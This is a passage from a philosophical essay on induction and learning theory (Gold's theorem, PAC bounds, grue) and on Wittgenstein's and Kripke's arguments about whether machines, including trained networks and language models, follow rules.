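Predictions about the world raise the same issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) compares two ways of finding out whether all ravens are black by looking at ravens one at a time. After seeing one black raven, a bold ornithologist says that all ravens are black, and withdraws the claim if a raven of another colour turns up. A sceptical ornithologist says only what the evidence establishes, so he is never wrong, but if all ravens are black he never answers the question.

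The bold method is guaranteed to settle on the right answer, but nothing signals when it has done so. In William James's phrase, "no bell tolls." Any method with this guarantee must answer "all black" after some finite number of black ravens, even though the next raven could be white. A learner guaranteed to reach the truth about the ravens must therefore be capable of error on the way. This makes precise Turing's suspicion that infallibility and intelligence conflict, at least for questions of this form. His machine that tested *n*² + *n* + 41 would also have corrected itself if it had kept checking.

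A learner may also need to change its mind when no observation has refuted its current belief. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Any finite number of black swans is compatible with the first hypothesis, because they might all be exceptions, so a learner that waits for a contradiction could keep a false belief forever. The Encyclopedia proposes switching whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour. Eventually the exceptions run out, and the share of swans with the true majority colour rises above 70% and stays there. But no fixed number of changes is enough for every possible sequence of swans.

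### Errors that examples cannot expose

In 1967, Gold applied the same standard to language learning. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives the definitions. A language is a set of sentences. A trainer presents sentences from the language one after another, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, whatever sequence the trainer presents, all its guesses are correct from some point on. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner can identify every language in the class.

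Gold proved that some simple classes of languages are not learnable from positive examples alone. To illustrate, let numbers stand for sentences. Let L₁ contain only 1, L₂ contain 1 and 2, and so on, and let L∞ contain every positive whole number. A cautious learner, which always guesses the smallest set that includes everything it has seen, will identify each finite set but never L∞. A learner that guesses L∞ from the start gets the infinite set right, but if the trainer is using L₅, the learner will never see a number that contradicts its guess.

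No strategy can succeed with all of these sets. The trainer repeats 1 until the learner guesses L₁, then repeats 2 until it guesses L₂, then 3, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the trainer keeps repeating the same number, and the learner fails on that finite set. If it makes every guess, the trainer eventually presents every positive number. The learner should then settle on L∞, but it changes its guess infinitely often. The same argument applies to any infinite sequence of growing sets together with the set that contains exactly their members.

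Negative examples remove the difficulty. If the trainer goes through the numbers in order and says whether each one belongs, the learner can guess L∞ until the trainer excludes a number, at which point it can identify the set. So whether a learner can correct an error depends on the kind of evidence it receives as well as on the learner.

Many cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem to show that children must have inborn knowledge of grammar, since people rarely tell them which sentences are wrong. Johnson argues that this conclusion does not follow, though he also rejects several popular objections to the theorem. How complicated a grammar is makes no difference to the theorem, because a machine that always guesses English "learns" English. Counting a sentence as wrong because it has never been heard does not help the learner either, because the proof applies to every possible learner.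 Johnson's own objection is that Gold's standard is far from what anyone expects of children. Under that standard, a learner must succeed on every possible sequence of sentences, however strange, but has no deadline. Children learn in normal surroundings, within a few years, and need only come close to the language around them.

### How many examples are enough?

The lack of a deadline also limits what we can conclude about machines from learning in the limit, since a learner could be wrong for a billion years and still meet the standard. In 1984, Leslie Valiant proposed a different standard, later called probably approximately correct learning, which allows a small amount of lasting error but limits the number of examples the learner can need.

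Suppose that someone draws examples at random and independently, always from the same source, and labels each one according to a target rule. The learner has a finite class *H* of candidate rules, which includes the target. It chooses any candidate that fits all the examples. A rule's error is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new example from the same source. The bound is

*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/*δ*))/*ε*

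Here *m* is the number of examples, |*H*| is the number of candidate rules, and ln is the natural logarithm. We accept an error of at most *ε* ("approximately"), and a chance of at most *δ* that the learner's rule has a larger error ("probably").

The proof is short. A rule with error above *ε* has a chance below 1 − *ε* of fitting one random example, so its chance of fitting *m* of them is below (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is at most e^(−*εm*). There are at most |*H*| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |*H*|e^(−*εm*). Requiring this to be at most *δ* and solving for *m* gives the bound.

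With about a million candidate rules (|*H*| = 2^20), an accepted error of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, the calculation is (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05, which rounds up to 370 examples. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 14 examples.

A learner that meets this standard can still be wrong. Its rule may fail on one new case in twenty, and the 370 examples may have been an unlucky sample, which the learner cannot detect from the examples. The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same source. Suppose all the exercises given to Wittgenstein's pupil used numbers below 1000. "Add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, then 4" agree on every case that could have come up, so both rules have an error of zero by this measure, and the guarantee gives no reason to prefer 1002 to 1004 as the number after 1000.

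### Why some bias is necessary

The bound depends on keeping the class of candidates small. A task with three yes/no inputs has 8 possible cases, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules for answering "yes" or "no" to each case. After a learner sees the correct answers for 5 of the cases, 8 rules still fit, one for each way of filling in the other three answers.

If the learner guesses "yes" for all three unseen cases, it gets three right under one of the eight rules, two right under three rules, one right under another three and none right under the last. That is 12 correct answers out of 24, or 50%. Any other set of guesses gives the same average, because for each unseen case four of the rules give "yes" and four give "no". This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over every possible rule, no learner does better than another on cases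 it has not seen.

The theorem gives every rule the same weight, even haphazard ones, and we have no reason to think that the rules we meet in the world are all equally likely. A learner can therefore do better than chance only if it prefers some rules to others and the preference suits the task. Such a preference is called an inductive bias, and one led the one-weight program to double rather than add one.

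Any actual machine has such a bias because it is finite. Parisi calculates that ten yes/no inputs give 1,024 possible cases and 2^1,024 possible rules. A machine whose behaviour depends on 100 switches can respond in at most 2^100 ways, so it can represent only a tiny fraction of those rules. Parisi compares this with Plato's idea that examples select a rule already in the mind, which he thinks is roughly right for a machine with a fixed design.

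### Green and grue

If a learner prefers simple rules, its choice depends on the vocabulary used to state them, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than a rule that changes colour at a certain date, but Goodman's word "grue" lets us state such a rule just as briefly: "All emeralds are grue." A thing is grue if someone examines it before a time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, but the two rules make different predictions about emeralds first examined after *t*.

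"Grue" seems more complicated than "green" to us because our definition of it mentions a time, *t*. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise, would see it the other way round. They would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise", so to them our rule would be the one that changes at *t*.

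Measuring simplicity by the length of a computer program helps only a little. Parisi gives the standard result that changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. That amount hardly matters for very long programs, but "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, then 4" differ by only a few symbols, so a suitable choice of language could make the second rule shorter than the first.

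Learning theorists have another answer, which counts changes of mind instead of measuring length. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or all are grue for some unknown *t*. A learner that predicts green until a blue emerald appears changes its mind at most once. A learner that predicts a switch to blue after three emeralds may have to change to "all green" when the switch does not happen, and then change again if a blue emerald turns up later. To be sure of changing its mind at most once, a learner must not predict grue while every emerald so far is green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument works in either vocabulary, because it depends only on which observations rule out which hypotheses.

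But the learner's prediction also depends on which hypotheses are on the list. Suppose the list instead says that either all emeralds are grue, with *t* at the start of 2040, or they depart from this pattern at some unknown time and never return to it. Before 2040, a learner that avoids unnecessary changes of mind should now predict grue, because "all green" is just one way of departing from the pattern. The argument doesn't depend on language, but someone still has to decide what belongs on the list, and the bias comes from that decision.

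### Why large networks generalise

Large neural networks seem to have hardly any bias, because they can fit almost anything. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained ordinary image networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks learnt all 50,000 labels in one standard dataset perfectly, though the labels had no pattern that could carry over to new photographs. Networks of the same design do well on new photographs when trained with the true labels.

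Valiant's kind of bound cannot explain this success if it counts every rule a network could represent. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^32,000,000 settings, so for an error of 5% the bound requires more than 440 million examples, far more than networks of this size usually need.

Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that large networks have a soft inductive bias, meaning that they can represent nearly any rule but favour simpler ones among those that fit the data. The earlier proof is easy to adapt. Before seeing any data, give each rule *h* a weight *p*(*h*), with the weights adding up to no more than 1, and divide the permitted chance of failure in the same proportions. For a rule that fits every example, ln|*H*| in the bound then becomes ln(1/*p*(*h*)). If a rule takes *k* bits to write down in some agreed code, it can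 have weight 2^(−*k*). A rule of 1,000 bits would then need just under 14,000 examples for the same 5% and 1%, however many other rules the network could represent.

The same calculation applies to the random labels. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, and for a description that long the bound requires more than 50,000 examples at any error rate below 100%. The bound therefore gives no assurance about new cases, even though the network can fit the labels.

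Giving rules different weights helps explain learning only if real networks favour the rules with the most weight. In an early idea of how they might, Parisi's essay defines a machine's propensity for a rule as the proportion of the machine's possible settings that produce that rule. It reports Carnevali and Patarnello's suggestion that machines generalise well only when this proportion is not too small. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, examined a similar quantity for small yes/no tasks and found that networks with random settings computed simple rules far more often than complicated ones. By combining these frequencies with how well each rule fitted the data, the researchers could predict fairly accurately which rules trained networks would learn.

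This is good evidence that small networks have the bias, but it is less clear how much the bias explains the success of very large ones, since the training method and the data matter too. Goodman's problem also still applies, because whether a rule is simple for a network depends on how its designers encode the inputs and connect the weights. They could build a network whose inputs encode "grue" instead of "green". The networks succeed because many of the tasks people give them happen to be simple for networks with their design.

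### Where the target comes from

The procedure for the halting question follows its fixed rules perfectly, yet it gives wrong answers and corrects every one of them. A machine that follows rules mechanically can therefore make errors and correct them, and it doesn't need certainty to do so.

In each case, however, the theorist has said beforehand what counts as correct. Gold's learner succeeds if it settles on the language the trainer is using, and Valiant's succeeds if it comes close to the target that generated the labels, even if those labels include 54 for 7 × 8. Whether a program halts doesn't depend on what anybody wants, but the halting procedure's output "never halts" can be wrong only because the person who set up the problem decided that it means the program never halts. Someone must also supply Gold's and Valiant's learners with a class of hypotheses, and they may never find the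 right answer if it lies outside that class.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that learning in the limit cannot answer Kripke's sceptic, who asks what makes it true that a speaker meant addition rather than quaddition. A learner can test a universal claim by assuming it is true and giving it up at the first exception, but this works only if the words in the claim keep the same meaning as the cases accumulate, and the sceptic disputes that they do.

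Some of the mathematics around this argument is weak. Barman and colleagues state that a property is computable in the limit if and only if a machine could list everything that has it and a machine could list everything that lacks it. That is the condition for deciding a property outright, since one could wait for any case to appear on one of the lists. Their claim contradicts Putnam's theorem, and the halting example refutes it, because a machine can list the programs that stop but not those that run forever, yet the question is computable in the limit with one change of mind. They also state that a learner cannot solve even these one-change problems if it treats different unfamiliar cases as about equally probable, whatever it has seen in training. As with the eight rules that fit five answers, this is a problem for learners with no useful bias about new cases, but many learners have such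 a bias.

Their main argument doesn't need either claim. Suppose a learner watches someone do sums and has to work out which function he is computing. The candidates are addition and every variant that agrees with addition below some number and gives 5 from there on. The learner guesses addition and switches if the person ever answers 5 to a large sum. This is the emerald problem again, and the learner will find the right function with at most one change of mind, provided that the person always answers correctly for the function he means. If he sometimes slips, the answers he gives will differ from the answers he ought to give, and the learner needs the answers he ought to give.

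Learning in the limit therefore deals with underdetermination, whereas the sceptic's doubt is about indeterminacy. Even if the learner could see every answer the person will ever give, the sceptic would still ask what makes some of those answers mistakes. Barman and colleagues also ask what justifies assuming that new cases will resemble the training cases, but that is the older problem of whether the future will be like the past. Valiant's bound depends on the assumption that it will, and a good answer to this problem would still not tell us what "plus" means.

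## Is a machine that does what a rule says following the rule?

A calculator that displays 125 for 68 + 57 accords with the rule for addition. To follow the rule, it would also have to give that answer because of the rule and treat the rule as a standard. Wittgenstein's later writings contain several reasons to doubt that a mechanism does this by itself, though his readers disagree about whether he meant them as objections to Turing, or to the idea of thinking machines at all.

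He drew a related distinction in the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in 1933–34. Suppose someone looks at the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and writes 1, 4, 9, 16 beneath them. The second row accords with the rule of squaring, and with any number of other rules. But if the person first writes down a formula for squaring and works from it, that rule is involved in producing the row in a way that no other rule is.

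By this measure a computer comes closer to following a rule than a planet does. In *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, Proudfoot and Copeland point out that we can calculate a planet's path with an algorithm, but nobody thinks the planet works through an algorithm to find out where to go next. A computer contains its program, so changing a stored instruction changes what the computer does, whereas changing an astronomer's equations has no effect on the planet. Since the computer's output depends on a written rule, anyone who denies that it follows the rule has to explain what else following a rule requires.

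### The machine as a symbol

Sections 193 and 194 of the *Philosophical Investigations* concern the idea that a machine's future movements are somehow in it already. Wittgenstein observes that people use a machine, or a drawing of one, as a symbol for a particular way of moving. An engineer who sees a drawing of a gear with 20 teeth driving a gear with 40 concludes that the larger gear turns once for every two turns of the smaller. Real gears, unlike those in the drawing, can slip or snap, so the engineer's conclusion doesn't reliably predict how they will move. People become confused when they treat the movements of real gears as being as certain as those in the drawing, and imagine that the movements are already present in the machine in some mysterious way. Wittgenstein says that we think this when we are doing philosophy. The thought fades when we ask how we actually talk about what a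 given machine can do.

Gandon argues in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise* that Wittgenstein objected only to the temptation to generalise from the machine model, not to the model itself.

A program listing is like the drawing. It determines the output for someone who reads it as programmers have learnt to. A physical computer's next state also depends on whether its circuits are sound. If the computer shows 5 for 68 + 57, its owner will look for a fault, because he judges it by the listing. Only the machine as a symbol is unable to break its rules, and so follows them better than any person could.

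### Interpretation and custom

In section 198 Wittgenstein asks how anyone can tell from a rule what to do at a particular point, when any action could fit the rule on some interpretation. Adding an interpretation doesn't help, because people could interpret its words in different ways too. He then considers someone who turns right at a signpost and has been trained to react to it this way. An imagined critic objects that this explains only what caused the person to turn, not what following the signpost consists in. Wittgenstein replies that a person follows a signpost only where people regularly use signposts, as a custom.

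Wittgenstein therefore thinks that there could not have been just one occasion in human history on which one person followed a rule. In section 200 he imagines two people from a tribe that has no games, who sit at a chessboard and go through the moves of a match, with all the thoughts that chess players have. An onlooker who knew chess would say that they were playing it. He then imagines that the match is translated by fixed rules into yells and foot-stamping, and that the two people yell and stamp instead. He asks what right anyone would have to call this a game, even though the yelling and stamping could match a game of chess move for move.

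Section 201 concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. It says this grasp shows, case by case, in what people call following the rule and going against it. Section 202 adds that thinking you are following a rule is different from following it, because otherwise nobody could wrongly believe they were following one.

In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein also imagines a calculating machine that came into existence by accident. An animal walks over its keys, and the machine produces the product of 25 and 20. Does it calculate? Lupacchini quotes Wittgenstein's comment that mathematical signs must also have a use "in mufti", meaning in civilian life, as when people count chairs or settle bills. Nobody has ever used the accidental machine's signs for anything. On this view, it lacks a place in a practice. Having the right thoughts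 would not make up for that, since the yelling players might have them too.

The philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett hold that a being follows a rule only within a practice that involves justifying actions by the rule, using it to notice and correct mistakes, criticising departures from it, and explaining and teaching it. They conclude that computers no more follow rules than planets comply with laws. Durt, in *From Calculus to Language Game*, accepts this but allows that a computer can contribute steps to human rule-following, especially in calculation, where the rules are rigid. He thinks most conversation needs a more creative kind of rule-following that is much harder to simulate. The comparison with planets is too strong, since no planet contains a text of the laws of motion, but Hacker and Bennett's conditions do not depend on it.

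### Turing at the 1939 lectures

The published notes of Wittgenstein's 1939 lectures on the foundations of mathematics record an exchange with Turing about whether a calculation is a kind of experiment. Turing compared telling a man to put weights in a scale pan and see which way the lever swings with telling him to look up figures in a table and see the result. "In both cases one wants to see what will happen in the end," he said. Wittgenstein replied that an interest in the outcome does not make something an experiment. In a calculation, people have already fixed what counts as obeying the rules, so the result is right or wrong, though an experiment could show whether somebody obeys them.

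People can use the same computer process to test a machine or to calculate. An engineer with a new chip enters 68 + 57 to find out whether the chip works, and 125 is evidence that it does. An accountant enters the same figures to find the sum. The computer may go through the same states both times, which supports Wittgenstein's view that calculating depends on how people use a process as well as on what happens in it.

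Wittgenstein had spoken of putting results into "archives", where people keep them as standards for later use. Turing also asked what happens when he does a multiplication that is not in the archives, since there is no end to the multiplications one might do. Wittgenstein compared this to counting to a number that nobody has counted to. He raised the possibility that every new multiplication makes a new rule. But when he imagined archives that held a general rule and a few examples, he said of the next example that "we recognize it".

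In another lecture, Wittgenstein described rules for chess that don't mention the edge of the board. Lupacchini reports Turing's comment that the teacher would not jump off the board but the pupil might. Turing also remarked that in practice people do not seriously reinterpret rules. Wittgenstein thought this remark very important, and it is close to his own conclusion in section 201.

They disagreed more sharply about contradictions. Wittgenstein suggested that a contradiction in a logical system does no harm as long as people draw no conclusions from it. Turing replied that one could still reach any conclusion without breaking this rule. He was right about standard logic, where one can infer "*p* or *q*" from *p*, and then infer *q* from "*p* or *q*" and "not *p*", whatever *q* is, without ever writing "*p* and not *p*". A mathematician who sees where such a proof is heading can stop, but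 a mechanical procedure needs an exact instruction for when to stop, and Turing had shown that forbidding inferences from a contradiction is not enough.

### "These machines are humans who calculate"

Wittgenstein's comment about Turing's machines comes from his *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*, where he added that one could also express Turing's point as a game. The game has a numbered list of rules, each of which produces an endless row of digits. Under a new rule, the player copies the first digit of the first rule's row, the second digit of the second rule's row, and so on. If this new rule is itself tenth on the list, then at the tenth digit the player must write whatever he writes there. Any digit would accord with that instruction, so there is nothing for him to obey or disobey.

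Commentators disagree about the remark about humans who calculate. In *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI* (1998), Stuart Shanker found it obscure but read it as a criticism of Turing. Penco reports in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that Shanker thought the remark depends on the difference between mechanically following a rule and following a mechanical rule.

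Suppose a bank clerk adds up columns while thinking about her lunch. She is following the rule mechanically, but if a colleague queries a figure, she can check it against the rule and admit a slip. "Mechanical" here describes how she works, whereas in "mechanical rule" it describes an instruction so simple that carrying it out takes no insight. Turing's 1936 analysis showed that a human calculator could work entirely from such instructions. It does not follow that a device with no insight is following them. The clerk can work inattentively because she has already mastered the rule, and she remains answerable to it. When Wittgenstein wrote that he follows a rule "blindly", he too was describing a competent person.

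A defender of Turing might say that breaking a calculation into smaller and smaller steps eventually leaves nothing to understand. Someone on Shanker's side can answer that a person could misread even the instruction "if you see a 1, move right." Smaller steps make mistakes rarer, but they do not turn an instruction into a mere cause.

Proudfoot and Copeland dispute Shanker's 1987 claim that Turing thought his 1936 work entailed that the mind is a machine. They reply that it does not entail this, and that there is no reason to think Turing believed it did. The Church-Turing thesis says that a Turing machine can simulate any system whose behaviour some algorithm can calculate. Whether the brain is such a system is a question for science, and Turing's 1936 paper itself proved that there are things no algorithm can calculate. So when Turing likened the brain to a digital computer, he was proposing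 a hypothesis.

Proudfoot and Copeland also point to the networks that Turing described in 1948 and called unorganised machines. These were simple two-state units, connected largely at random and synchronised by a clock. Turing expected that suitable training could organise them for any required job, given enough units and time. A critic who thinks of Turing's machines as clerks with rule books therefore has only part of his view. None of this shows that a machine follows rules in the sense that Shanker cared about, and Proudfoot and Copeland do not claim Wittgenstein as an ally of computational psychology. They argue that Wittgenstein's later philosophy did not commit him to computational psychology, and that his attack on older pictures of the mind applies to much of this newer one.

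Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, rejects the idea that the two men were opponents. She dates the first draft of sections 193 and 194 to after Wittgenstein's discussions with Turing and their friend Alister Watson in summer 1937, and reads them as a response to Turing's analysis of a single step in a calculation. On her reading, Turing had made logic ordinary by modelling it on a person who works from a table without thinking. Wittgenstein credits him with this but warns readers against treating the model as a super-machine whose results are fixed independently of anything people do. Floyd also disagrees with the many readers since Putnam and Kripke who have assumed that Wittgenstein was attacking functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by the part they play between inputs, outputs and other states, as a Turing machine's states are.

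The dates support Floyd's claim that Wittgenstein was responding to Turing, but they do not show how friendly the response was. Wittgenstein's biographer Ray Monk, who describes the 1939 lectures as "propaganda" against Turing's way of thinking, was still unconvinced by her in 2017. Functionalism only became a recognised theory in the 1960s, so Wittgenstein can hardly have set out to refute it, but his remarks might still count against it. Floyd and Shanker agree on the main point, that rule-following is found in what human calculators do, but disagree about whether Turing lost sight of it.

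The most recent of these readings, Lupacchini's, also stresses agreement. She cites the logician Robin Gandy, who noted that Turing's analysis does not refer to calculating machines because they emerge from it as a codification of human calculation. She then extends the parallel to Turing's later work. Wittgenstein held that a sign has its meaning in use, and she thinks the imitation game similarly treats intelligence as something shown in an exchange, not a hidden property of one player. She finds no explicit evidence that Wittgenstein influenced Turing, whereas Floyd says that Turing acknowledged a debt to his conversations with Wittgenstein. Her parallel gives only limited support to the view that the machine follows rules. If use is what matters, a few minutes of typed conversation is a small sample of it, and the accidental calculator would also do well in a short arithmetic test.

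### How could learning a rule begin?

The argument that interpretations run out also raises a problem for human learners. Suppose a child can learn to use a word only by learning the rule for it, and her teacher states the rule in other words. She must already understand those words, so she must have learnt the rules for them, and so on without end. Wilfrid Sellars set out this regress in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954). Applying a rule raises another regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the suggestion that a competent adder has a general instruction engraved on her mind "as on a slate". That instruction is as open to deviant readings as the plus sign was. If she needs a further rule to read it, she will need another to read that rule, and so on, so she will never start adding.

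*Wittgenstein And Computationalism* reports that the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed an innate language to stop the regress of learning. He held that people use this language, which works like a computer program, to learn their first language. The paper gives the Wittgensteinian reply that an innate language is a contradiction in terms, because languages are social practices. Even if an innate language were possible, its sentences would still need to be applied.

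Computers apply their instructions without a regress. When the control unit in Turing's example reaches the 17 that stands for addition, the machine's wiring makes it add, without any further instruction. A chain of instructions can therefore end in a plain reaction. But as Wittgenstein's critic objected about the signpost, a reaction looks like a mere effect, with nothing right or wrong about it.

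Sellars looked for something between merely conforming to a rule and obeying one with the rule in mind. He called it pattern-governed behaviour, and his example was the dance of a bee returning from a clover field. The bee does not intend to dance, but each wiggle fits the pattern because natural selection favoured bees whose wiring produced the whole dance. Training can do for children what selection did for bees. In later papers, Sellars explained that parents, who know what a child ought to say when she sees something red, encourage responses that fit and discourage others. The child therefore comes to respond as she does because the pattern is correct, although only her parents can yet think of it as correct.

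A trained network can meet this condition fairly easily. If engineers reward a network for labelling wolves "wolf", it has the weights it has partly because that response fits the engineers' standard. Language models are a less clear case, because they are trained mostly to predict the next word of existing text, and no engineer needs to have a particular grammar rule in mind. But the people who wrote the text learned grammar from parents and teachers, so the model learns the pattern from them indirectly, through their writing.

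But meeting Sellars's condition is only a beginning. He pointed out that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, though nobody thinks the chimes grasp this. The rule is for the people who make and repair clocks. A child is not obeying rules in Sellars's full sense until she joins the people who can state the rules, criticise their own speech and train others.

Hannah Ginsborg thinks that even a beginner has something the chimes lack. A child who has learnt to recite 2, 4, 6, 8 may say "42" after "40" without being able to say that she is adding two. If asked why she did not say "43", she may answer that 42 is just what comes next. On Ginsborg's view, she takes "42" to be appropriate to what came before, and she can do this without first recognising a rule that she must follow. Ginsborg calls this attitude primitive normativity. It ends the regress in a reaction that the child herself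 regards as fitting, whereas a parrot could make the same sounds without regarding them in any way.

A learner's sense that an answer is the right way to go on cannot by itself make the answer correct. Wittgenstein's pupil, who wrote 1004 after 1000 when asked to keep adding 2, was also sure that this was how to go on. Ginsborg's proposal helps to distinguish a learner from a parrot, but we need a further account to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

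It is harder to say whether a network could have this attitude. A language model might assign a probability of 99% to "42" as the next item, but a weather program can assign the same probability to rain without holding that it ought to rain. Engineers could also train a network to label its own answers as fitting or unfitting, but the labels would be further outputs, and the same question would apply to them. A machine might one day have the attitude if taking an answer to be appropriate is a matter of behaviour, such as defending the answer, withdrawing it and correcting it unprompted. If it requires a conscious sense of fit, no agreed test would show whether a machine has one.

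### From drill to responsibility

In the *Brown Book*, Wittgenstein describes children learning simple languages through examples, rewards and punishments, and likens this to training animals. Turing's child machine would learn in much the same way. Wittgenstein did not think such drill alone amounted to following a rule. In the *Blue Book* he compared it to installing an electrical connection between a switch and a bulb, and distinguished it from the case where the learner uses an expression of the rule.

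Part of what changes during a lesson is how the teacher treats the pupil. At first she guides his hand, and if he writes the wrong figure she guides it again. Later she shows approval or disapproval and expects him to act on it. Eventually she holds him responsible by asking for his reasons, telling him that he should have known better, and letting others rely on his sums. An accountant has to answer for a wrong figure that a beginner would be excused for writing.

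The history may not matter once the pupil is competent. If training only produces a certain state of the brain, a pill that produced the same state would do as well. Diane Proudfoot, in *Robots and Rule-following* (2004), credits Wittgenstein as the first to argue that no machine could be intelligent without the appropriate history. The question is a practical one for neural networks, because engineers can copy a network's weights to a new computer in minutes. Anyone who thinks history matters needs to say whether the copy inherits it. Perhaps it does, since a copied text keeps its connection with its author, but identical weights that arose by chance would be like the accidental calculator.

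The word "learning" applies more broadly than "following a rule". *Wittgenstein and the Concept of Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (Vázquez Hernández, 2020) compares the everyday use of "learning" with its use by engineers, who apply it even to a program that fits a straight line to data. The paper concludes that both uses belong to a single "family resemblance" concept, Wittgenstein's term for a concept whose cases overlap in various ways but share no one defining feature. On this account, saying that a program learns need not imply that it has a mind, and it leaves open whether the program follows the rule it has learnt.

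### Applying the tests to language models

Philosophers who see Wittgenstein as friendly to artificial intelligence can point out that he described thinking as operating with signs and understanding a language as mastering a technique. Penco argues that if those descriptions are enough, it is very hard to deny that current chatbots think. He also reports Xu's (2016) reply to Shanker, which is that his criticisms apply to the older kind of artificial intelligence but not to networks that learn.

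Penco nevertheless thinks that the comparison with people stretches the concepts of thinking and understanding almost too far. Children learn to speak from very little language, surrounded by things they can see, touch and care about, while models need enormous quantities of text and start with the most advanced products of a civilisation. A model may also form categories that people cannot grasp. A speaker takes on commitments when she asserts something, and Penco regards keeping them as an ethical matter that no technique can replace.

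The contrasts in data and upbringing show that models learn differently from people, but that alone would not prevent them from acquiring the same ability. A difference in categories is more serious, since a model that sorts cases differently may disagree with people on a case nobody has tried. Barman and colleagues draw on Kripke to raise a similar worry, arguing that success on examples does not show which function a model has learnt. The point about commitments comes closest to what Wittgenstein requires in his remarks on custom.

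Bennett and Hacker's conditions no longer exclude machines as plainly as they did in 2008. A chatbot asked to check a sum can cite the rule for carrying, point out a mistake, correct it and explain the rule to a child. Bennett and Hacker could reply that the chatbot only produces the sentences people use when they do these things. To defend that reply, they would have to rely more on the practice around the sentences, in which speakers have to stand by what they said.

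Chatbots take part in that practice only partially, at best. When a user points out an error, a chatbot will often admit it and use the correction for the rest of the conversation. But its weights usually don't change, so it may repeat the mistake with the next user unless some record of the correction carries over. To get the mistake fixed for everyone, a user has to complain to the company.

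## Does anything in the machine itself settle which rule it follows?

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke set out an argument that nothing inside a person, such as an accountant's thoughts, settles whether they are adding. He soon extended the argument to machines, so it also covers a calculator's circuits. An internal answer would have been simpler than one that relies on a custom, which lies outside any single calculator or accountant.

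### Plus and quus

Suppose that Ann has never added numbers as large as 57. (The number is only an example. Whatever sums she has done, some numbers are larger than any that came up in them.) Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, going by what she has always meant by "plus", she should have answered 5. Perhaps she meant not addition but quaddition, or "quus" for short, which Kripke wrote as ⊕:

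*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All the answers Ann has ever given fit both functions.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which "125" can be correct. The sceptic accepts that it is correct in the arithmetical sense, because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. It is correct in the metalinguistic sense only if Ann uses "+" for addition, and the sceptic questions whether she does. Kripke grants that anyone who sincerely believed the quus hypothesis would be crazy. But if the hypothesis is false, some fact about Ann must make it false, and the sceptic lets her look for that fact anywhere in her behaviour or mind, with a perfect memory. He asks about her past meaning only because the two of them need a shared language in which to argue. If no fact made it true that she meant addition in the past,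 the same problem applies to what she means now.

Kripke required two things of any fact offered as an answer. It must single out addition from all the functions that agree with Ann's answers so far, so that the correct answer to 68 + 57 is 125. Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu call this the extensionality condition in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The fact must also show why Ann is justified in answering 125 and is not just guessing. This is the normativity condition, and philosophers disagree about what it demands. Some think that meaning addition obliges Ann to answer 125. Others think that her meaning must guide her and give her a reason for her answer. Still others deny that meaning has any normative force beyond sorting answers into correct and incorrect.

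Someone who doubts induction still accepts that the next emerald will have some colour, whereas Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which rule a person follows. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, points out that the sceptic's challenge doesn't depend on new cases either. Even if Ann had answered 125 to this question last week, she might have meant quus and miscalculated, so her answer wouldn't settle what she meant.

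Ann might reply that she had a general definition in mind. Mathematicians define addition with two axioms, *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + (*y* + 1) = (*x* + *y*) + 1, which together determine the sum of any two whole numbers. Kripke noted that many people use "+" well without having heard of such laws. Even a mathematician would have to say what she meant by "any two whole numbers", and the sceptic could suggest that she meant any two below 57. It wouldn't help if Ann had a special feeling whenever she used the word "plus", because she couldn't work out the answer to a new case from a feeling.

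### Kripke on machines

Ann might also compare herself to an adding machine. The machine's workings seem to embody addition, and perhaps her brain's do too. Kripke discussed this idea in his book and returned to it in lectures in 1984. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) describes one of these lectures from a transcript. He reports that Kripke stressed he was now speaking for himself, not for Wittgenstein. Kripke's main target was the computational version of functionalism, which Putnam proposed in 1967 and later abandoned. On this view, multiplying in one's head is one's brain running a certain kind of program. Kripke asked what makes a program, or a device that runs it, a multiplier.

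A machine that multiplies seems to follow a rule that gives the product of any two numbers. But a brain has limited storage, so Kripke thought it was more realistic to compare it to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no extra paper. Such a machine can add numbers of any length if it receives their digits in pairs from the right, because it only has to remember whether to carry 1. It cannot multiply numbers of unlimited length, as Kripke explained in his lecture.

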